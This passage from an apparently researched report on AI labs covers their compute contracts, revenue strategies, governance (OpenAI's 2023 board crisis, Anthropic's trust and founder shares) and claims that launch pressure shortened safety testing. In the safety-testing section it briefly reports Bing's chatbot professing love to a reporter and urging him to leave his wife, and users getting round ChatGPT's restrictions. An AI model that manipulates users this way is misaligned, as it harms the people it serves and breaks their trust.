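| SpaceX, May 2026 agreements | Nearly $45 billion | May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. Anthropic cannot avoid these payments by giving notice, although construction delays could reduce or postpone what it owes Microsoft.

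The SpaceX lease is very different because either company can end it on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for the use of xAI's Colossus data centres, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. With the 90-day notice period, Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any given time, at the full price, which is a twelfth of that total.

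Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX up to October, which raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. The 90-day exit described in SpaceX's prospectus applies to the May agreements and may not extend to the later ones. If it did, Anthropic's firm cloud commitments would fall from $475 billion to roughly $360 billion, and the eight-year average from $59 billion to about $45 billion a year.

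Anthropic can use the exit if demand falls, but SpaceX can also use it to take the computers back, for example to train Grok. Anthropic would then have to replace the capacity within three months, probably at short-term prices. Anthropic has a similar option to leave a $45 billion deal with Nscale, which rents out Nvidia chips, under a condition related to a project in West Virginia.

### When money in the bank removes the pressure

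A lab with enough savings can pay its suppliers through a bad year without rushing a product. Anthropic's savings of nearly $250 billion, including the proceeds of its listing, are three and a half times the first year's computing bill.

Anthropic had costs of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding computing and the donation charge. If those quarterly costs stay the same, the computing payments follow the November schedule and Anthropic raises no more money, its revenue will determine how long its money lasts.

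| Revenue after September 2026 | Savings run out |
|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | Late 2030 |
| Falls immediately to half that rate | Mid-2029 |
| Stops completely | Late 2028 |

These dates are probably a little early, because the $5.7 billion includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of unused credit. It could therefore delay a product for months in 2027 and still pay every supplier, so its contracts cannot force it to release any particular product that year.

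Savings do not entirely remove the need for revenue. Anthropic owes $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, far more than it has, and it raised its existing cash to fund growth. If it relied on savings, shareholders would see the balance shrink every quarter, and the share price could fall long before the cash ran out.

OpenAI has less room for disappointing sales because it is still raising money to cover its losses and has promised to spend an additional $350 billion with Microsoft and Amazon. If sales fell short, it would need more money from investors but have a harder time persuading them to provide it.

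## Why does the need for revenue lead some labs to consumers and others to businesses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have to earn a great deal to pay their suppliers, but the published terms don't require them to earn it from consumers. OpenAI runs the world's most popular chatbot but now gets most of its revenue from businesses. Anthropic has sold mainly to businesses from the start, and relatively few consumers use Claude. Google and SpaceX, which own DeepMind and xAI, have their own reasons for wanting a chatbot.

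### What each lab sells, and to whom

| Lab | Users | Main sources of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | More than half from businesses; most of the rest from consumer subscriptions, with a little advertising |
| Anthropic | 5.4% of US internet users (forecast for 2026) | About 80% from businesses that pay according to use; the rest mainly from subscriptions |
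| Google DeepMind | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | Google's subscriptions, cloud sales and search advertising |
| xAI | 117 million a month (March 2026) | Computer rental, and advertising and subscriptions on X |

OpenAI began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue coming from consumers. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, expected businesses to provide half of revenue by the end of the year. They did so by August, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. From June to July, OpenAI's total revenue rose 20% and its revenue from businesses rose 32%. If consumers and businesses each provided about half of the total in June, consumer revenue also grew, but by only about 8%.

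OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* reports that the ads' run-rate revenue grew from $100 million in March to $1 billion at the end of August. That was still only about 2.5% of OpenAI's total at the time.

Anthropic sells no advertising, and Rijo found no sign in its prospectus that it plans to (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). About 11,900 of its customers spend more than $100,000 each (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026). But office workers who do not write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average, even on Claude's plan for large organisations. Most of Anthropic's revenue probably comes from programmers and companies that build Claude into their own software.

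Alphabet does not publish Gemini's revenue, but Gemini also helps protect Google Search, which brought in about $198 billion in 2024. Losing 1% of that would cost Alphabet roughly $2 billion a year, so a free chatbot that keeps people using Google can be worthwhile even if it earns nothing itself.

SpaceX does not publish Grok's revenue separately either. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* reports that SpaceX's whole AI unit took in about a third less in the first quarter of 2026 than Twitter alone did in the quarter before Musk bought it. X includes Grok in its paid memberships, and in March more than twice as many people paid for X as for Grok itself. Grok can therefore help SpaceX by keeping people on X, even if few of them would buy a chatbot on its own.

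### When free users pay for themselves

No lab publishes how much a free user costs. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, the 2026 figure is about $12 per user for the year. A typical free user almost certainly costs less, because the total also covers subscribers and businesses, who use the models more heavily.

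OpenAI's leaked accounts give a different figure for 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports a cost of revenue, the direct cost of what a company sells, of $7.5 billion. Some internet companies record the cost of serving free users as marketing instead. If OpenAI does the same, part of that cost is in its sales and marketing expenses, which rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026).

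Paying users are profitable to serve. OpenAI's "compute margin" is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users (Fortune, 2025). The Information put it at about 70% in October 2025. On a $20 subscription, that leaves about $14 before staff, marketing, training and Microsoft's share of revenue.

Suppose a lab gains 100 million users, and that:

- each free user costs $6 a year to serve;
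- each subscriber pays $200 a year, of which $60 goes on computing and $40 to an investor with a 20% revenue share, leaving $100;
- advertising brings in nothing, $1 or $10 a year per free user, after any revenue share.

The table shows the yearly effect on the lab's profit, before training and other costs.

| Share of new users who subscribe | No advertising | $1 per free user | $10 per free user |
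|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $494 million loss | $395 million loss | $496 million gain |
| 5% | $70 million loss | $25 million gain | $880 million gain |
| 8% | $248 million gain | $340 million gain | $1,168 million gain |

Without advertising, the lab needs about 5.7% of its new users to subscribe. On average, about 8% of OpenAI's users do, but its newest users may be less willing to pay than its first ones, who sought the product out. Many of the newest users also live in countries where $20 a month is a large sum. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India for less than $5 a month, which brings in more subscribers but leaves less profit on each.

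Advertising matters most when few people subscribe. ChatGPT's advertising in August was worth roughly $1 a year per free user, so the middle column is closest to OpenAI's position. The right-hand column is ambitious but not absurd, since Meta earned about $50 in 2024 for each person who used its apps daily. If a lab can earn more from advertising to a free user than it spends on serving them, it no longer needs that person to subscribe and has a reason to look for more users everywhere.

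Timing also affects the result. Three years of free service cost $18 per user in this example. The lab recovers that if 6% of those users then subscribe for three years. Investors have to cover the cost in the meantime, and they can cut the wait short by refusing to fund the next round.

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so growth helps to pay for training if new users bring in more than they cost to serve, and adds to the loss if they bring in less. A lab can reduce the cost of serving users by limiting free messages or answering them with a smaller model. It can also reserve its most expensive features for subscribers, in which case the need for revenue keeps those features from most of the public.

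### Why investors have valued users who pay nothing

Investors may accept losses on free users if they expect a few companies to dominate the market. A person who has used one chatbot for a year has past conversations and saved preferences there, and may not want to start again elsewhere. Free users also supply data. OpenAI may train its models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on business customers' data. Anthropic adopted a similar opt-out policy for consumers in 2025.

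Consumers can also help a lab sell to their employers. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in April, and Dresser argues that this makes it easier to introduce at work because employees already know how to use it. Part of what OpenAI spends on free users is therefore marketing for its business products.

OpenAI's managers have treated the loss of users as an emergency. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Axios (2025) lists OpenAI's need for money among the pressures on him, but calls Gemini the real threat. Press reports said the order also postponed work on advertising. If so, OpenAI briefly put off a source of revenue to defend its market share. It began testing advertisements two months later.

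OpenAI came under scrutiny again in the spring, when a news report said it had missed internal targets for revenue and user growth. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that the company was beating its plan "at the highest level", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). Companies preparing to go public do not usually have to defend their number of free users, so investors evidently still cared about that number.

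Anthropic's listing let investors compare the consumer and business approaches. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes the research firm Emarketer's forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, but only 5.4% would use Claude. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said the listing would show whether the market considered AI "a consumer story or an enterprise story". Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI was struggling to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

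Investors still paid more for each dollar of annualized third-quarter revenue at OpenAI (about $31) than at Anthropic (about $22). The difference may partly reflect the value of ChatGPT's audience, but Anthropic's way of counting sales through partners also makes its figure look lower.

### The turn to business customers

One business customer that spends $100,000 a year brings in as much revenue as 500 subscribers who each pay $200 a year. If 8% of users subscribe, a lab needs more than 6,000 users to get 500 subscribers. A business that pays by usage also covers the cost of its heavy use, while a free user who asks more questions adds to the lab's costs without adding revenue.

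Selling to businesses does not guarantee good margins, however. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, or 15% of its revenue, on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A year earlier it spent about 88%, even though it already sold mainly to businesses. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as more efficient models or better prices.

OpenAI saw from Anthropic's success in coding where it was losing sales. Quartz (2026) reports that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, told staff in July that the company had been trying to catch up with Anthropic. OpenAI promoted its own coding tool, Codex, which had 3 million weekly users by April. It also introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that does office tasks for business customers. By mid-August, its coding and work products had 20 million weekly users, according to Sacra. That is less than 2% of ChatGPT's audience,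 but sales to businesses already made up more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

In March 2026 OpenAI also announced the end of Sora, a consumer app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, about six months after launching it. A spokesperson referred to growing demand for computing and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier that month that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wanted staff to focus on coding and business users and avoid "side quests".

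OpenAI gave up money from an investor by closing Sora. Disney had agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion and license its characters for use in the app, and press reports said that the agreement ended with the app. OpenAI could afford the loss because it had just announced $110 billion of new investment. Its shortage of chips was more serious than any shortage of cash. Video uses a lot of computing power, and OpenAI could earn more by selling that power to businesses. Doing so would also have strengthened its case for a stock market listing, but neither OpenAI's explanation nor Simo's reported remarks mentioned investors.

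Relying on business revenue also has risks. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, conducted by the consulting firm Bain. Four in ten reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were noticing how much they spent on Claude. By August, Friar had told shareholders that business customers had become more careful about value for money, and OpenAI had cut prices across its models. A lab that relies on large customers therefore has a reason to keep consumers too, because thousands of subscribers are unlikely to cancel at once.

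### AI in products that people already use

A company that owns a phone operating system, a browser or office software can put AI in front of people without waiting for them to choose it. Google started placing AI summaries above its US search results in May 2024 and offers no setting to turn them off entirely. It has also added Gemini to Android phones, Chrome, Gmail and its office software.

Microsoft added Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models, to its consumer Office subscriptions and raised the US price by $3 a month in January 2025. Customers could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot, but Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft that October, alleging that the company had hidden this option from about 2.7 million people. Microsoft made Copilot the default and so collected revenue directly from people who may not have wanted it.

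Other companies sell placement on their devices. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on its phones. The payments included a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of Gemini's advertising revenue. In September 2025, the judge in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly banned exclusive deals for Gemini but allowed Google to pay for placement.

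Apple lets Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT, by default only after asking the user, and chose Gemini as the basis for its own next models. OpenAI has no phone system or office suite of comparable reach, so it depends on people seeking out ChatGPT or on other companies agreeing to offer it. In October 2025 it launched a browser, Atlas, where it can set the defaults itself. X gives Grok a similar advantage, though on a much smaller scale than Google's.

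The companies that have gone furthest with default placement did not have to raise money from investors. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison quoted in 2024, wrote that Google and Microsoft "shoved AI into everything in a panicked race", whereas OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for iPhone and eight months to release one for Android. OpenAI was losing money throughout that period and had just received a large investment from Microsoft.

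Competition and concern about their share prices could both explain why Google and Microsoft hurried, but a shortage of cash could not. The same is true of Google's merger of its AI research groups.

Default placement also makes user numbers harder to interpret. Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to use it, while someone who sees an AI summary above search results may have wanted only the results. A company can count both as AI users, and investors who reward high numbers give it a reason to put AI in as many places as possible.

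### Revenue pressure without a consumer launch

The need for revenue does not always push labs towards the public. Anthropic has made enormous compute commitments, but Claude has the smallest reach of the three main US chatbots and the company sells no advertising. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic's focus on businesses meant it did not need code reds. SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic, a competitor of Grok, and so earns revenue that does not depend on releasing anything to the public.

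Within a year, OpenAI has responded to the need for revenue by putting advertisements in ChatGPT, closing Sora and shifting its attention to business software. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) connects the advertising announcement with pressure to justify OpenAI's valuation before a listing. That pressure would explain the shift to business software equally well. A critic who argues that it caused a particular consumer release would also have to show why that release was a better way to raise revenue or attract investors than selling to companies.

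Features that a lab develops to win business customers can still reach consumers within months, even if the lab never expected consumers to pay for them. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent that opens files and operates other software, for professional work and released it as a preview in January 2026. In September, the company began merging Cowork with its general chatbot so that people can move from asking a simple question to giving the agent a task. OpenAI is also combining ChatGPT and Codex in one app.

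## Can investors overrule a lab's board or founders?

OpenAI's investors had no vote when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 or when he returned five days later. The episode is still the clearest test of what investors can do to a lab they do not formally control.

### Five days in November 2023

A six-person nonprofit board governed OpenAI at the time. Its members were Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Investors had agreed in their contracts that OpenAI's mission came before their returns.

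- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company.
- Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.
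- On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them there unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, also signed.
- Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

Microsoft could not vote, but it had other ways to hurt OpenAI. The news site Semafor reported that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was in the form of computing. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could hire the people who understood it.

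Thrive had a different kind of influence because it was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and had not yet sent the money. Press reports said Altman's departure put the sale in doubt. Some investors also considered suing the board, according to Reuters, but Altman returned before any of them did.

The employees posed a more immediate threat than the investors, because OpenAI could have survived for months without new investment but not for long after losing nearly all its staff. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible, since it gave hundreds of people a place to continue the same work together. But without the staff, Microsoft would have had only two executives and a licence. Investors therefore helped reverse the decision but probably could not have done so alone.

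The pending share sale makes the two groups harder to separate. Employees stood to make a lot of money if Altman came back and the sale went ahead, as it later did. Many also trusted him and thought the board had explained itself badly. In their letter, they criticised the board's competence and did not mention the sale, so the evidence does not show how much the money mattered to them.

Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 for a lawsuit brought by Musk. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, and he described the board as inexperienced. At the trial in 2026, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

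It is less clear that investors overturned a decision about safety. Gioino writes that safety was reportedly one reason for Altman's dismissal. But the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it.

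Microsoft gained little formal power from the crisis. It received the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 and later added Microsoft to the case. He argued that they had taken a charity he had helped fund and used it to enrich themselves. He sued as a former donor, though by then he also owned a competitor. According to the Free Press Journal, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. No OpenAI investor could have removed Altman or reversed the restructuring by voting.

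In February 2025 a group led by Musk also tried to buy control, offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, and Musk could not take it to shareholders, as he could have in an ordinary company, because a nonprofit has none.

Evidence in the case showed that control had been in dispute since 2017, when the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wrote in an email that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever objected that the plan could give him lasting control over AGI. In private notes, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and speculated about how he himself might become a billionaire.

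According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. The second argument implies that OpenAI changed its legal form partly because it needed money to keep up.

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors decided only the question of timing, not whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

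Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and the restructuring stands unless he wins. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Fortune (2026)).

### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

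The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove them. This power does not depend on the size of its stake, which shrinks as OpenAI sells more shares. Investors cannot replace the board even if they own most of the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities in their states. In return for not opposing the restructuring in October 2025, they obtained several commitments:

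- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own rules would permit it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
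- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

If OpenAI wanted to launch a consumer model before a funding round closed, the committee could block the launch, and no investor could vote to overrule the committee.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the arrangement changes much. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. The same people must therefore protect the mission while also discussing the company's next funding round. Fried does not expect the directors to do anything drastic soon, but he argues that a structure has to work with their successors too.

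OpenAI's mission statement used to include the word "safely", but the company dropped it when it restructured. Fried thinks the change matters little, since the Foundation still has to focus on safety under its agreement with the attorneys general.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to balance profit with the public benefit when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, after its May 2023 funding round.

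The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three (Zinner 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees appoint one another by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. When Anthropic listed, one of the five trustee positions was vacant. The four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, national security expert Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and physicist Christopher Stubbs.

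The trust has not always had a majority in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie. One of the shareholder directors, Yasmin Razavi, held a seat that certain investors filled by themselves. Since the listing, all three shareholder seats have gone to a general vote in which the founders have the majority, so investors can no longer fill a seat by themselves.

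Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees can advise the company and replace directors who ignore their advice, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they cannot stop a release themselves.

Some observers also question whether the trustees have the right expertise. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, wrote before Stubbs joined that the trust seemed well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to consider the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

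### How Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust

Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). With ordinary shares alone, he and the other founders would have been a small minority. A special share called Class F, which the seven founders hold through a joint company, gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits.

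Based on figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic's seven founders each had about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 10% of the company between them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes.

Public shareholders can decide a vote only if most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if 60% of the ordinary shares back a proposal and 40% oppose it, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. The Class F share loses its power if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

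The Class F share does not count in elections for the trust's four directors, so the founders cannot replace them on their own. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through Class E shares, which also carry no profits and count only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported beforehand that the employees would act as tie-breakers on some issues, while Popular AI describes votes on specified protections. Weakening the trust probably requires both a shareholder majority, which the founders supply, and separate approval from the employees.

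Before the listing, shareholders held this power. Lawyers who worked on the trust explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of shareholders could act against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. The new share classes appear to have moved the decision from investors to the company's leaders and employees.

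Investors can still have influence through the share price. Anthropic's employees own ordinary shares too, so they lose money when the price falls. If the trust blocked a profitable product, investors could sell, the price could fall, and employees might vote with the founders against the trust. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its concern about safety might equally vote to support the trust.

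### Ten votes a share at SpaceX and Alphabet

xAI and Google DeepMind have no trust or foundation above them. Their parent companies give the founders extra votes instead. At SpaceX, Musk holds shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one. Someone who owned only ten-vote shares would need just over 9% of such a company to outvote everyone else, and Musk owns far more than that.

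Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have a little over half of the votes at Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each. Another class of shares has no votes. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and each time the founders' votes have been enough to defeat the proposal.

| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Votes of outside investors | Separate body for the mission |
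|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Cannot elect the board | The Foundation and its safety committee |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four; the founders' majority normally decides the other three | 49.9% at most in the general vote | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk in the majority | A minority | None |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin in the majority | A minority | None |

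In all four cases, outside investors cannot replace the board against the wishes of whoever controls it. They can only persuade that person or group, refuse to invest more, or sell their stakes.

### What public benefit law requires, and who can sue

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, while SpaceX and Alphabet are ordinary companies. Directors of a public benefit corporation have broad discretion in how they balance profit with its public purpose. They meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve.

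A board could therefore delay a chatbot for six months over a safety concern, and shareholders who sued over the lost sales would have little chance of winning. The board could also decide to release the chatbot on time because revenue pays for safety research, and that decision would probably be just as hard to challenge in court.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, they must own at least 2% of the shares, individually or together. At OpenAI's latest valuation, 2% is worth $25 billion, so only its largest backers could sue alone. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, and a campaign group could afford to buy them.

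People who use Claude or ChatGPT cannot sue over how directors weigh safety against profit. They can bring ordinary injury claims, and OpenAI faces several over deaths that families link to ChatGPT. But such claims come after the harm, and they concern a particular product rather than the directors' decisions.

The attorneys general have more power over OpenAI than over Anthropic because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity. They can go to court if the Foundation neglects its purpose or breaks the 2025 commitments. Anthropic has no charity above it, so they can't supervise its trust in a comparable way.

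### Can investors have power without votes?

Supporters of these structures think founders who cannot lose a vote are free to put safety ahead of quick profits. Investors seem willing to accept this. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, but they still bought every share on offer. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Over the longer term, technology companies with unequal votes have done better in their first three years on the market than those with one class. This doesn't show that the extra votes caused the better results, because founders of promising companies may be better placed to demand such terms.

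Toner and McCauley drew the opposite lesson from their time on OpenAI's board. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for government regulation. OpenAI's later funding rounds support part of their argument. Its investors could not vote to remove the profit caps, but they made some of their funding conditional on a restructuring, and OpenAI then removed the caps.

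Fried thinks something similar could happen again. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement. That would reopen negotiations over the safety committee's powers when OpenAI most needed money.

Suppliers that are also investors can have further influence through their contracts. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. He cautions that having these rights does not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

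Fried thinks some investor power is useful. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student, compare the labs with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales through the brand's Israeli licensee, and Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits. The next year, Unilever overrode the directors by giving the licensee permanent rights.

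In Fried's view, OpenAI's directors made the same mistake in 2023. They wanted a safer company, but afterwards Altman was still in charge and several of the people most concerned about safety had left. Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because a large majority of investors could end the trust, which would discourage trustees from going too far. He said this in June, before Anthropic published its new share classes. If founders and employees now hold that power, the check no longer works the same way.

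His comparison is based on only three companies, and the Ben & Jerry's dispute had nothing to do with a dangerous product. He also treats the directors' defeat as proof that they should have avoided the confrontation, but trustees who always back down before investors object would not protect anyone.

Apart from voting, investors' power depends largely on how soon the lab needs more money from them. Anthropic has enough cash to ignore unhappy shareholders for some time. OpenAI was still looking for investors in December 2026, so a buyer of new shares could ask for almost any condition, including changes that no shareholder could impose by voting.

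Founder control also blocks investors who want more caution. A pension fund could not outvote Musk if it feared lawsuits over a new Grok feature, or Anthropic's founders if it thought the company was moving too fast.

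## Has pressure to launch shortened safety testing?

Boards and founders decide when a lab releases a product, and critics accuse them of setting launch dates that leave too little time for safety testing. Before a launch, a lab's staff and sometimes outside specialists try to make the model do harmful things, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The lab usually publishes the results in a document called a system card or model card. These documents rarely include how long the tests took, so most information about that comes from leaks.

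### The chatbot race of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Developers had used related models for months, but OpenAI did not publish how long it had tested the chatbot itself. *The New York Times* later reported that managers feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and had told staff in mid-November to release one within two weeks. Toner, then a director, said the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

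ChatGPT often invented facts, and users soon found ways around its restrictions. In March 2023 a software bug also showed some people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI's documented motive for hurrying was competition. The preview was unlikely to be an attempt to impress an investor, because OpenAI's staff did not expect it to attract much attention. A success would still have been useful, because OpenAI was discussing more investment with Microsoft, according to press reports from October 2022.

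Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. The company had tested earlier versions in India for months, and some users there had complained of rude replies. A week after the launch, the chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that the chatbot tended to go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions, and limited each conversation to five.

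*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too soon. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it.

Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". On the day of the launch, the company told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft did not need to raise money, but it clearly thought shareholders would like the product.

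Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The fall came too late to explain the hurried announcement, but it could have influenced what Google did next. Google had reason to be careful because some investors disliked the error, but also to hurry because others thought Microsoft was winning.

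Google spent another six weeks testing Bard with employees and selected outsiders before opening it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. It also reported that a Google manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the assessment.

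### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders.

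Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

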